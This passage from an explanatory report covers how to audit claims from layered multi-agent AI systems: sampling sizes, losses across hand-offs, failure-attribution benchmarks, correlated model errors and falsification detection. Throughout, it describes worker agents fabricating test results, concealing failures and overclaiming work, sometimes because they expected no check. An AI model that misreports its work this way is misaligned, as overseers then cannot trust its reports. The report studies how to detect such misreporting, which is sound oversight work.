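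A sample large enough to detect a problem may be far too small to measure it. Suppose the checker samples 50 claims from a list of 1,000 and finds two false. The best estimate of the prevalence is 4%, or 40 false claims on the whole list. In a PCAOB example that uses the same arithmetic, an auditor who finds $3,000 of overstatements in a sample of 50 items from 1,000 projects a total of $60,000. But two false claims in 50 are compatible with a prevalence anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so the system could be fairly accurate or very poor.

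The sample size for an estimate depends on the margin of error. If the checker examines $n$ of $N$ claims and the true prevalence is $p$, the 95% margin is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\cdot\frac{N-n}{N-1}}.$$

The second fraction shrinks the margin of error as the sample covers more of the list. If 5% of the 1,000 claims are false, the checker needs 314 checks to estimate that rate to within two percentage points and 647 to estimate it to within one. Detecting at least one false claim with 95% probability takes only 57 checks.

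### Tolerable rates and sampling risk

Auditors often want to know whether errors are rare enough to accept, a goal between detection and estimation. The FRC calls the highest acceptable rate of departures from a company's procedures the *tolerable rate of deviation*. In checks of sums of money, the corresponding term is *tolerable misstatement*. *Sampling risk* is the risk that the auditor reaches a different conclusion from a sample than from the same check of every item. The auditor may accept bad records or reject good ones because the sample was unrepresentative. Mistakes in the checking itself are a separate *non-sampling risk*, which remains even if the auditor examines everything.

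The PCAOB suggests that a tolerable rate of 5% or less may be reasonable when the auditor wants strong assurance from the sample alone. If a sample of 60 contains no deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk of the true rate exceeding 5% is acceptably low. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a 4.6% chance of such a sample when the true rate is 5%. With two or more deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high. A single deviation is harder to interpret, because a true rate of 5% produces one or none in 60 about 19% of the time.

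A test that allows no errors can reject a good system. A system with a true prevalence of 2% is well within a 5% limit, but it would fail about 70% of the time if the test allowed no false claims in 59 checks. An auditor who expects some errors therefore takes a larger sample and allows a few. For a tolerable rate of 5% and a 5% risk of wrongly accepting, the sample sizes in the AICPA guide rise from 59 when the auditor expects no deviations to 93 at an expected rate of 1%, 181 at 2% and 361 at 3%. The guide includes the largest of these only as illustrations and doesn't suggest that such a test would be worth its cost.

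The 5% figure may be too high for agents' reports. The PCAOB offers it for tests of procedures, such as whether someone signed off a payment, and notes that a payment without a signature may still be correct. A false claim about a test result, however, is already an error in the report. With a tolerable rate of 5%, a company would accept up to 50 false claims among the 1,000, which is hard to defend if a few of them could make the release unsafe.

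When even a low rate would be unacceptable, as with fraud, auditors use *discovery sampling*. According to the GAO, the auditor chooses an intolerable rate and a desired probability of finding at least one case if the rate is that high, then reads the sample size from a table. In the release example, an intolerable rate of 1% and a probability of 95% require 258 checks. If all 258 are clean, the auditor concludes that the rate is below 1%, with the same caveat about what 95% means.

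### Checking in stages

The checker doesn't always have to finish the sample. In discovery sampling, the GAO lets auditors stop at the first error because it shows that something is wrong. If ten of the 1,000 claims are false, a checker who plans 258 checks and stops at the first false claim will examine about 88 on average. If 50 are false, the average falls to about 20. Only a clean or nearly clean list usually takes all 258 checks. However, stopping early leaves no good estimate of the prevalence. If the first false claim turns up on the tenth check, for example, 10% is not a reliable estimate for the whole list.

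A *sequential* plan allows for some errors and sets rules for when to stop. The AICPA gives an example with up to four stages, for a tolerable rate of 5%, a 10% risk of wrongly accepting and an expected rate of 0.5%. In terms of claims, the rules are:

| Claims checked so far | Accept if the number false is | Check more if it is | Stop and reject if it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1 to 3 | 4 |
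| 101 | 0 or 1 | 2 or 3 | 4 |
| 152 | 0 to 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 203 | 0 to 3 | – | 4 |

A checker who finds one false claim among the first 50 examines another 51. If all of those are true, the checker accepts the list after 101 checks. If 0.5% of the claims are false, the plan takes 65 checks on average, compared with 77 for a fixed sample that carries the same risk, but an unlucky checker may need all 203. Some auditors give up before the last stage when the early results are poor, because the extra checks would take more work than accepting the list would save.

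The checker has to choose the stopping rule before seeing any results. Suppose a company requires 60 clean checks but discards any sample that contains a false claim and draws another 60. If 5% of claims are false, a single sample comes out clean 4.6% of the time, but the chance of getting at least one clean sample in three attempts is about 13%. The AICPA's plan avoids this problem because every false claim still counts at the next stage and raises the number of clean checks required.

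Each false claim also gives the checker a lead. The FRC requires auditors to investigate the nature and cause of every error. They may treat an error as an anomaly only in extremely rare cases, after further work has made them highly certain that it doesn't represent the other items. If several errors share a feature, such as a location or time period, auditors may check every item with that feature. Similarly, if a leaf worker reported on a file that its tool had failed to open, the checker could search the logs for every other worker whose tool failed in the same way and check their reports.

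## Where in the hierarchy to check

A random sample of leaf claims measures only how accurately the workers report. The person who decides on the release reads a final report that two more layers of agents have condensed, and each layer can introduce errors. Which reports are compared and how the checks are spread across workers and branches can change the detection rate as much as the number of checks does.

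### Faithful summaries of a false claim

Checks between adjacent layers miss a false claim that starts at the bottom layer if every later agent repeats it accurately, as with the misread bar chart that Reid and colleagues describe. Suppose one of the 200 workers reports that all 48 payment tests passed but never ran them, and the claim reaches the final report unchanged. The reports all agree, so a checker can find the fabrication only by reading the worker's trace, which contains no test run.

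More reliable summarising doesn't correct errors already in the material. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) had a small model rewrite a work brief of twelve facts at each of six hand-offs. After the third, Zeng replaced the name of a person responsible for a task with a false one. The false name survived the remaining hand-offs in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the message format, and the true name survived in 86% to 100% of otherwise identical chains. Nothing else in the brief could have revealed the swap. A lead agent that can't open the underlying files similarly has nothing to check such an error against.

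Adjacent-layer checks are still worth making, because checking a sample of leaf claims misses errors introduced in higher layers. In the power-grid case from Reid and colleagues, where one agent took "stable" to mean repaired, a checker could verify every leaf claim and still miss the misleading announcement. Comparing the announcement with the report beneath it would expose the mistake and require reading only two texts.

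A deep check that starts from the final report can find both kinds of error, because it follows a claim through every layer to the work. It takes much more work when one claim summarises many others. "All modules pass their tests" might rest on claims from 200 workers, one each. If just one of those claims is false, the summary is false too, but a checker who traces it to five workers chosen at random has only a 2.5% chance of finding the error.

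### How losses add up

If each hand-off distorts or wrongly drops a share $e$ of the claims, and no later agent repairs them, the share that survives $h$ hand-offs intact is $(1-e)^h$. The release example has three hand-offs, which end in the worker's report, the intermediate report and the final report. At 3% per hand-off,

$$0.97^3 \approx 0.913,$$

so about 91% of claims survive and almost 9% do not. A checker who examined each hand-off separately would find an error rate of 3% every time and might accept all three, because 3% is below the 5% that auditors often tolerate. To keep the total below 5%, each hand-off would have to lose less than about 1.7%.

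Real losses are less regular than this. Zeng found that with a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at least 97.3% of the facts survived six hand-offs in every format, and most of the small loss occurred at the first rewriting. The small model preserved between 61% and 82%, equivalent to losing 3% to 8% per hand-off. But when it wrote in JSON, a structured data format, it lost 20% at the first hand-off and only about 5 percentage points over the next five. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) also found that losses slow down. Over 50 rounds of delegated editing, even the strongest model's score fell below 60%, with two to three times as much loss in the first half as in the second.

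Zeng told the agents to pass on everything, but an intermediate agent has to select and combine what it receives, which is probably harder. Zeng cites an earlier pipeline in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages, and attributes such drops to stages that transform their input.

Repeated summarising is especially damaging. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) tested six models on 56 small text-based games with hidden rules. A single agent played eight times and kept its whole history, while in another condition eight agents played once each and inherited only a 300-character note from the previous player. By the end, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four plays.

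Liu then let the writer of each note read the full record of all earlier games, but kept the 300-character limit. In the games where the chain had lost most, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss. Telling the writers to record their evidence or keep a structured ledger made little difference. Most of the loss therefore came from writing summaries of summaries, not from the length limit. The agents had to work out rules over several games, so a plain test result might survive repeated summarising better.

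Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that repeatedly merging summaries can amplify invented details, and got better summaries from Llama 3.1 models by adding passages from the source document. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) compares pipelines whose stages see only the previous stage's output with pipelines whose stages also see the original problem, and reports losses of up to 40 accuracy points at the handoffs between stages. Letting the lead agent open the original output, as Anthropic suggests, can reduce such losses, but it won't help with a fabricated test result unless the lead agent or someone else looks at the trace.

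### From claims to records and from records to reports

Auditors test records in two directions. In an example from the ACCA, a professional body for accountants, they look for a machine listed in the equipment register to check that it exists, and they look up a machine from the factory to check that the register is complete.

A reviewer checks *downward* by starting from a claim in a report and looking for the work that supports it. In an *upward* check, the reviewer starts from a randomly chosen record, such as a test run in the log, and looks for its result in the reports. An omitted result leaves no claim to start from, so only an upward check can find it. A downward check is needed to find a wholly fabricated claim, which has no record behind it. Either check can find a distorted claim, such as a report of three warnings when the scanner gave five.

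Suppose the release traces contain 2,000 test runs, 40 of which failed, and the workers left 20 of the failures out of their reports. Only 1% of the runs are omitted failures, so a checker who drew runs at random and looked for them in the reports would need about 280 to have a 95% chance of finding one. But software can first pick out the 40 failed runs from the log, and checking five of those at random gives about a 98% chance of finding an omitted failure.

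An upward check can continue past the worker's report to the intermediate agent's, which may omit a failed test that the worker reported. Whether that is an error depends on what the company requires reports to contain. The company could require every report to give the total number of failed tests in the work it covers, so that the checker can compare totals between layers even when a summary doesn't name individual tests.

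A checker who starts from the claims or the log won't find a file that no agent opened or mentioned. To find such files, the checker has to start from a list that doesn't depend on the agents' work, such as the repository's list of files, and look for each selected file in the traces.

### Clusters of false claims

Suppose that 10 of the 200 workers fabricate all five of their claims and the other 190 report accurately. The list then contains 50 false claims, a prevalence of 5%. A checker with time for 50 claims could audit ten whole workers or take one claim from each of 50 workers. The standard detection formula gives the rates if it counts workers instead of claims:

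$$1-\frac{\binom{190}{10}}{\binom{200}{10}}\approx 41\%, \qquad 1-\frac{\binom{190}{50}}{\binom{200}{50}}\approx 95\%.$$

The checker examines 50 claims either way, but once it has checked one claim from a worker, the other four add nothing, whether the worker is fabricating or honest. To reach 95% by auditing whole workers, the checker would need to audit 51 of them, or 255 claims.

Choosing 50 claims at random from the whole list gives a detection rate of 92.8%, slightly below the 95% for one claim per worker, because a random draw sometimes picks the same worker twice. Whole-worker audits are inefficient because the false claims are clustered. If the 50 false claims came from 50 different workers, auditing ten whole workers would detect at least one of them 95% of the time, and checking one claim from each of 50 workers would do so about 93% of the time.

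Statisticians measure the cost of clustering by the *design effect*, the factor by which it inflates the variance of an estimate compared with a simple random sample of the same size. If the checker examines $m$ claims from each selected worker, the design effect is approximately

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$, the *intraclass correlation*, measures how alike one worker's claims are. It is 1 if each worker's claims are either all true or all false, and about 0 if false claims fall on workers at random. In the fabrication example, $\rho$ is 1 and $m$ is 5, so the design effect is 5, and 50 claims from ten workers are worth only ten independent ones. The standard error of the estimated prevalence, roughly its typical distance from the truth, rises from 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points. With a more moderate $\rho$ of 0.3, the design effect would be 2.2 and the 50 claims would be worth about 23.

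Errors will probably cluster to some extent in practice. A worker whose file reader is broken may get all five claims wrong, and a worker that has misunderstood its instructions may repeat the same mistake throughout its report. Errors that enter at a hand-off may be more isolated. Zeng inserted one false name into the brief and detected no effect on the other eleven facts, although for free prose the data could not rule out a loss of up to 13 percentage points.

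### The cost of opening a trace

Taking one claim per worker is less attractive if it takes a long time to open each trace. Suppose a ten-minute deep check consists of eight minutes to find the trace and understand the worker's assignment, and two minutes to verify the claim. Checking all five claims from one worker then takes 18 minutes instead of 50. In about 500 minutes, a checker could carry out any one of these plans:

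| Plan | Detection rate if 10 workers fabricate all five claims | Detection rate if 10 workers fabricate one claim each |
|---|---|---|
| One claim from each of 50 workers | 94.8% | 40.2% |
| Two claims from each of 41 workers | 90.5% | 57.8% |
| All five claims from each of 27 workers | 77.4% | 77.4% |

Checking one claim per worker is the best plan against workers who fabricate everything, even though opening the trace takes four times as long as verifying a claim. It is the worst plan against workers who fabricate a single claim, so a company that doesn't know which pattern to expect could reasonably check two or three claims per worker.

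Choosing workers first and then some of their claims is called *two-stage sampling*. If the aim is to estimate prevalence, the most efficient number of claims per worker is approximately

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{c_1}{c_2}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}},$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of opening a trace and $c_2$ the cost of verifying one claim. With costs of eight and two minutes, the formula gives four claims per worker if $\rho$ is 0.2, two if it is 0.5 and one if it is 0.8. A company can estimate $\rho$ by checking every claim from a few dozen workers in its early audits. If software later does most of the work of opening traces, $c_1$ falls and the checks should spread over more workers.

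### Dividing the sample among branches

A simple random sample can leave part of the hierarchy almost unchecked. In the release example, 50 checks average five per intermediate agent, but in more than a quarter of such samples, at least one of the ten agents' branches would get one check or none. *Stratified sampling* avoids this by dividing the list into groups and drawing a set number from each. The checker could take five claims from every branch, each from a different worker.

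Sampling each branch separately helps most when some branches have a larger share of false claims than others. If all 50 false claims were in one branch of 100 claims, five checks per branch would detect at least one of them 97.2% of the time, compared with 92.8% for 50 checks drawn from the whole list. If every branch had the same share of false claims, sampling them separately would hardly change the detection rate. The PCAOB notes that auditors can often use smaller samples if they divide items into fairly uniform groups, and suggests grouping by a characteristic related to the purpose of the audit. For agents' reports, that characteristic could be the intermediate agent, the model the worker runs on, or the type of claim.

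The checker can also sample risky claims more heavily, such as the 200 coverage statements in the release example. Suppose the checker examines 30 of these and finds nine false, then examines 20 of the other 800 claims and finds one false. Pooling the samples gives 10 false claims in 50, or 20%, which is far too high an estimate for all 1,000 claims because the checker deliberately oversampled the less reliable group.

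Weighting each false claim by the inverse of its chance of selection corrects this:

$$\hat K=\sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i},$$

where $S$ is the sample, $y_i$ is 1 if claim $i$ is false and 0 if it is true, and $\pi_i$ is the claim's chance of selection. Each coverage statement had a chance of 30 in 200, so the nine false ones represent 60. Each of the other claims had a chance of 20 in 800, so the single false one represents 40. The estimate is 100 false claims, or 10%. It is unbiased because a false claim enters the sample with probability $\pi_i$ and counts as $1/\pi_i$ when it does, so it contributes exactly one on average.

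A claim that can't be selected can never contribute to the estimate, which is why the FRC defines audit sampling so that every item has a chance of selection. Concentrating checks heavily on risky claims leaves other claims with very small chances, which makes the estimate less stable. In the example, one more false claim among the 20 would have raised the estimate from 100 to 140. Heavy concentration also leaves the rest of the list more exposed to a reporter who knows where the checks fall.

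The checker has to set these chances before looking at any results and leave claims chosen on suspicion out of the calculation. If the checker examines all 30 claims that could block the release and finds two false, those two count once each. The PCAOB does the same with sums of money, adding the errors found in items the auditor examined in full to the amount projected from the sample.

### What to do after finding a false claim

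The quickest next step is to check the worker's other four claims, because the checker already has the trace open. If 5% of claims were false, distributed at random, all four would be true about four times in five. If several are false, the worker probably has a general problem, and the checker should treat everything else the worker reported as unreliable.

The checker should next check a few other workers in the same branch to see whether the problem is confined to one worker. All 20 workers in a branch take instructions from the same intermediate agent, and Guo and colleagues showed that a detail in the instructions, such as a required answer format, can make agents much more likely to conceal failures. The checker should also search for the same type of error in other branches.

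Survey organisations do something similar when they suspect that interviewers are inventing answers. *A System for Detecting Interviewer Falsification* (Murphy, Baxter and colleagues, 2004) describes how a large American survey of drug use combines phone, mail and in-person verification with data on how each interviewer works. Staff use these data to decide which interviews and interviewers need extra checks.

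When a check finds a problem, how far to widen the search depends on the cause. According to the PCAOB, fraud ordinarily calls for broader consideration than an error does. It also says that an auditor who finds more errors than expected should reassess the risk and consider changing other planned tests. If a worker agent appears to have fabricated a result because it expected no check, its past clean audits are weak evidence that its other work is sound.

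The checker also needs to find where the error entered, and adjacent-layer checks work well for this. The checker compares the false statement with the report beneath it, then with the next one down, until reaching the trace. The error entered at the lowest point where the account is wrong. If the worker's report matches its trace but the intermediate agent's report doesn't match the worker's, the intermediate agent introduced the error, and the checker should compare the rest of that agent's report with the 20 reports it received. If the trace shows that a tool returned a wrong result, every worker that used the tool needs checking.

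*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly recommends blaming the earliest failure that the trace gives evidence for, because the last visible error may only be where the problem surfaced. The agents' own explanations can mislead. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) found that when no agent had named the true origin of a fault, an AI auditor identified it 4.1% of the time from the agents' reports and 60.3% of the time from the raw documentation.

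### Automatic attribution of failures

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models can find the agent and the step responsible for a failed task. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 annotated failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper defines the responsible step as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. Three experts spent 84 hours annotating the failures, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers.

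Giving GPT-4o the whole log at once was the best method for finding the agent responsible for a failure, and it was right 53.5% of the time. Showing the model one step at a time worked better for finding the step responsible, but only 14.2% of its answers were correct. On logs from a hand-built system, the model came within five steps of the right one 43% of the time when given the whole log, but accuracy on the exact step fell to nearly zero for the longest runs, which had 93 to 130 steps.

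These logs contained what each agent wrote but not everything it had received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded both for 220 failures in three systems. An AI agent that could search these full traces identified the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the responsible step in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the description of the system, its accuracy fell to 54% and 17%. Letting it rerun parts of the task to test its suspicions raised accuracy on the step from 30.3% to 33.3%, but hardly helped it identify the agent. In these tests it knew the correct answer to the original task, which an auditor often won't. Without that answer, searching the full traces identified the agent in 59.1% of cases and the step in 26.1%.

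The correct step is harder to guess by chance than the correct agent. *ReCast* (2026), which uses 175 of these failures to evaluate another method, reports an average of 25 candidate steps per run and a maximum of 59. Early mistakes were especially hard to find in one of the systems, where Chen and colleagues report step accuracy of 8% for failures that began in the first third of a run and 52% for those that began in the last third. An early planning mistake may have no visible effect until much later.

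Methods have improved since the first benchmark. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that turns a log into a map of which steps influenced which, and lets a second agent explore the map and check it against the log. It found the right step 55.2% of the time on logs from the automatically generated systems in Who&When, without knowing the correct answer to the task. Under the same conditions, the best original method found it 16.6% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. But these logs have at most ten steps, so the result may not carry over to long runs.

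The two benchmarks also assign blame differently. If a worker invents a fact and a verifier misses it, Chen and colleagues blame the verifier, because the system could still have recovered until then. The definition that Zhang and colleagues use would blame the worker's earlier mistake, provided that correcting it would have saved the task. An auditor needs to know about both, because the worker's mistake determines which other claims to check, and the verifier may have let through similar mistakes from other workers.

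An auditor who starts from a known false claim has an easier search than these methods do, because the auditor can trace the claim down through the layers. If a model does the search, its answer is better treated as a place to start reading than as a finding. Its errors matter less when a company wants to know which agent causes the most failures overall. On the hand-built system in Who&When, all three methods correctly identified that agent, a web-browsing agent, even though they were often wrong about individual cases.

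## Comparing sibling reports with one another

A deep check takes a person about ten minutes in the release example, while software can compare two reports from the same layer in seconds, without opening a trace. The company can give the same item to two workers and compare their answers, check whether figures from different reports add up, and look for statements that contradict each other or reports that are too similar. These comparisons are good at showing that something is wrong, but passing them is much weaker evidence that a report is right, because sibling workers often make the same mistakes.

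### Giving the same item to two workers

Suppose the company assigns the payment tests to two workers who can't see each other's reports. One reports that all 48 tests pass, and the other that 47 do. If both ran the same tests on the same version of the software, at least one report is wrong. The company learns this without knowing the right answer, but it doesn't learn which report is wrong or why.

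Survey organisations use planned overlap on a large scale, interviewing some households a second time to check that the first interviewer did the job. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *2010 Census Nonresponse Followup Quality Profile*, staff selected 1,894,664 cases for a second interview, 5.9% of those eligible. They found unintentional mistakes in 3.6% of these cases and falsification in 0.7%. The 12,912 falsified cases came from only 1,419 interviewers, about nine each. Most of the sample was random and designed to reach every interviewer at least once, but falsification was more common in the samples that targeted suspicious work.

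A mismatch between two reports is only a reason to investigate. In *Using Statistical Models for Sample Design of a Reinterview Program* (2011), Li, Brick and colleagues examined about 45,000 random re-interviews from a monthly US employment survey. Of these, 319 raised a suspicion of falsification. Supervisors confirmed 41 and cleared 139, in some cases because the respondent or the second interviewer had made a mistake. The other 139 remained unresolved. A mismatch is useful only if someone follows it up. OIG, an inspector general's office that reviewed the Census Bureau's work for paying clients, found that the Bureau had not checked whether discrepancies were due to falsification.

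### What agreement is worth

Two matching reports can both be wrong. If each worker is wrong about an item with probability $p$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both are wrong is

$$p^2+\rho p(1-p).$$

The probability that both workers are wrong about an item is the probability if they err independently plus the covariance of their errors, which is the correlation times the variance of one worker's error. If each worker errs with probability $p=0.1$, both are wrong about 1% of items when their errors are independent, and about 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies this reasoning to an AI auditor that may miss the same fault as the agent it audits.

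Comparing the reports is sure to expose an error only if exactly one worker is wrong. This happens for 18% of items if errors are independent and for 9% if their correlation is 0.5. When the workers agree on a yes-or-no question, the chance that their answer is wrong falls from 10% to 1.2% with independent errors, but only to 6% with correlated ones.

Two workers who are both wrong about a yes-or-no question must give the same answer, but independent errors about a number will usually differ. With ten equally likely wrong numbers, two wrong workers would match one time in ten, so only 0.1% of items would have matching wrong answers at $p=0.1$. The company therefore learns more by asking which tests failed than whether the module passed. But if both workers use the same broken test tool, they will probably report the same wrong list.

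An error that several agents make together because they share a model, tool, source or instruction is a *common-mode error*. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model of such errors from reliability engineering. Something that the workers share fails with probability $\gamma$ and makes all of them wrong. Otherwise, each worker errs independently with probability $q$. The probability that all $k$ workers are wrong is then

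$$\gamma+(1-\gamma)q^k.$$

If $\gamma$ is 5.3% and $q$ is 5%, each worker has an error rate of 10% and the correlation is 0.5. Two workers are both wrong 5.5% of the time, and a hundred workers are all wrong 5.3% of the time. If the second worker had the same error rate but nothing in common with the first, both would be wrong 1% of the time. This estimate is optimistic because some items are hard enough to mislead workers who have nothing in common.

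The correlation also limits how much information many reports can provide. The average of $n$ reports on the same question is about as informative as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent reports. The denominator is the design effect that also applies to several claims from one worker. At a correlation of 0.5, two reports are worth 1.3 independent ones and ten are worth 1.8. The number can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is 2 in this case. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, caution that it measures lost information and doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote.

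### How often errors coincide

In *N-version programming*, several people write the same program independently, and the system uses the output most versions agree on. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system from one specification, and the researchers ran each program on a million random test cases.

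Every program was right in more than 99% of cases, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 that independent failures would have produced. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Four programmers had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, but limited numerical precision made the results wrong in borderline cases. The students came from two universities, but in a preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both.

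Language models have made it easier to write extra versions, and *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with N-version programming again. But language models also make some of the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth no more than 2.6.

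All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli's figures also imply that all nine gave the same wrong answer on 29 of the 51. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. The human readers also disagreed about some of the sentences, so not every disagreement with their majority was a clear mistake.

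Stronger models do not necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies didn't help much, since the average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

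The correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open-weight one was only 0.07, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. With these averages, the formula for unequal error rates implies that a leading model and a small one would both be wrong on 3.6% of items, compared with 4.8% for two leading models. The mixed pair would disagree on 35% of items instead of 6.5%, usually because the small model would be wrong. A company would have to settle all those disagreements to benefit from the extra independence.

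Sibling workers often run on the same model, which may make their errors more correlated. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from one model, changing only the random seed. The judges had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. But all these figures come from judgments about text, and the correlation may differ for workers that run tests. A company could measure it for its own workers by giving two of them the same claims and deep-checking those claims.

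### Totals and contradictions

Some figures in sibling reports have to add up. Suppose one branch covers 400 files and its 20 workers report how many they read. If the total is 385, at least 15 files are unaccounted for, even though no report mentions them. A total of 400 is less informative, because two workers may have read the same 15 files while nobody read another 15. Lists of file names would reveal the overlap and the gap. But if a worker falsely claims to have read every file on its list, as many agents did in OverclaimBench, both the total and the lists will look correct.

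A checker can also reconcile figures from different branches where one part of the software passes data to another. If one worker reports that the billing service sent 10,000 invoices and another reports that the accounting service received 9,940, the checker should look for the missing 60. They may be waiting in a queue, in which case both reports are accurate.

Workers sometimes contradict each other even when no overlap was planned, because their assignments touch the same facts. One may report that the login module uses version 2 of an encryption library, and another that it uses version 3. Comparing every pair of the 1,000 claims would take almost 500,000 comparisons, so it makes sense to group the claims by file or component before looking for contradictions.

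Two reports may appear to contradict each other because they were written at different times. *The AI agent that deleted 474 of my files was right*, a developer's blog post, describes project notes that listed 14 repositories still to be converted. The notes were accurate when written, but a month later some of those repositories were empty and new ones existed. Rounding can also make reports appear to conflict. In an experiment that preceded Knight and Leveson's, programs that did equivalent calculations in a different order produced slightly different numbers and appeared to have failed. To avoid such false alarms, workers should state which version of the software each claim describes, and all use the same units and rounding.

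### Settling a disagreement

Repeating a whole task to settle a disagreement can take a lot of work. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum devised a method for computer programs that requires less, called *refereed delegation*. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) explains that two parties run the same program, and each can produce a hash of the computer's state after any step. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that in practice changes whenever the data does.

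If the final hashes differ, a referee asks both parties for the hash at the halfway point. If those hashes match, the referee searches the second half of the run; if they differ, the first half. The referee keeps halving the remaining stretch until it finds a single step where the parties agree on the state before and disagree on the state after. The referee then carries out only that step to see who was wrong.

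A run of 1,000 steps takes 10 halvings, and a run of a million takes 20. *BitVMX* (2024), a system for checking computations on Bitcoin, can use fewer rounds by dividing each stretch into more parts. With ten parts, 1,000 steps take three rounds, but each round reveals nine new hashes instead of one.

The parties must start from the same state and run the same deterministic program, meaning one in which a step always gives the same result from the same state. The referee must be able to obtain the data needed to replay the disputed step. At least one party must be honest, because if both reach the same wrong result, there is no dispute to settle, and if they make different mistakes, the search may expose one party's mistake and miss the other's later one.

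Agents meet these conditions only in part. They can take different valid paths to the same answer, so the first difference between two traces is not necessarily an error. Repeating a model's step may also produce different text. *Refereed Learning* (2025) studies how to verify properties of models that the checker can only query, and notes that the known protocols don't seem directly applicable. But many of the tools agents use are deterministic if the company fixes the software version and the data. A checker can usually replay a software build exactly, or a query on a saved copy of a database.

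For other work, the company can require workers to record the same kinds of intermediate results. The two workers who disagree about the payment tests might each record the software version, the list of tests, the result of each test and the total. If the versions and lists match and only the results of test 31 differ, the checker needs to rerun only test 31. If the versions differ, both reports may be correct. Rerunning the work cannot settle a dispute about a judgment, such as whether a security warning is serious.

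### Reports that are too alike

A worker that invents results may copy a genuine report and change a few details, as some survey interviewers and firms do with interviews. Kuriakose and Robbins (2015), in *Don't Get Duped*, looked for near-duplicates in more than 1,000 survey datasets. They counted two interviews as near-duplicates if more than 85% of the answers matched, and treated a survey as suspect if more than 5% of its interviews had such a match. Nearly one in five of the surveys were suspect by this measure.

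Simmons, Mercer and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys*, showed that honest interviews often exceed the threshold too. Two people who have a 95% chance of agreeing on each of 100 questions will agree on all 100 less than 1% of the time, but on at least 85 of them more than 99% of the time. In four closely monitored US telephone surveys, between 12% and 39% of respondents had a match above the threshold. In another survey, about religion, the figure was 39% among Mormons and 1% among Jews.

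The number of near-duplicates also rises when a survey has fewer questions, fewer possible answers or more respondents. So no single threshold works for every survey, and probably none works for every set of agents' reports. Honest workers that use the same model and template to test similar modules will write similar reports. A company could set its threshold using reports it has already verified, and could also compare details that ought to vary. Two separate test runs with the same running time to the millisecond are more suspicious than two reports with the same wording.

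Another approach is to compare each worker's general habits with those of its siblings. Schwanhäuser, Sakshaug and Kosyakova (2022), in *How to Catch a Falsifier*, tested this on 98 interviewers in a German survey of refugees, three of whom were known to have fabricated interviews. They combined 32 indicators, such as short interviews and a lack of extreme answers, into one score and flagged interviewers who scored more than two standard deviations above the average. This caught all three falsifiers and wrongly flagged two of the 95 honest interviewers. With a threshold of 2.25 standard deviations, the method missed two of the three.

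Both wrongly flagged interviewers had conducted fewer than five interviews, too few to show a reliable pattern. A leaf worker with five claims provides about as little evidence. The company would do better to pool reports from many workers that share a model or instructions and compare the groups.

Fabricated answers can also be hard to distinguish from real ones. In *How Worried Should We Be?*, Castorena, Cohen and colleagues (2023) checked audio recordings, locations and timing to identify 460 fabricated interviews during a Venezuelan survey designed to include 1,500. The fabricated answers varied less than genuine ones on 82% of the questions examined, but were largely plausible. For agents, the equivalent evidence is in the trace, so suspiciously similar reports are a reason to read the traces, not proof of fabrication.

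### Duties that every worker leaves to the others

A set of reports can be misleading even if every claim is true and no two conflict. The developer who wrote about the 474 deleted files had also sent eight agents to convert eight repositories to a new format. Each agent correctly reported success, but none had updated the shared tracking document, because each assumed the others might be editing it.

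In the release example, 20 workers might each test one module while nobody tests whether the modules work together. Deep checks of the agents' claims would find nothing wrong. Finding such a gap takes an independent list of required tasks, just as finding files that no agent opened takes an independent list of files. For each task, software can count the workers who claim to have done it. A count of zero reveals a gap, and a count of two or more may reveal duplicated work or conflicting changes. Naming one worker as responsible for each shared task makes such gaps less likely.

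### How much overlap to buy

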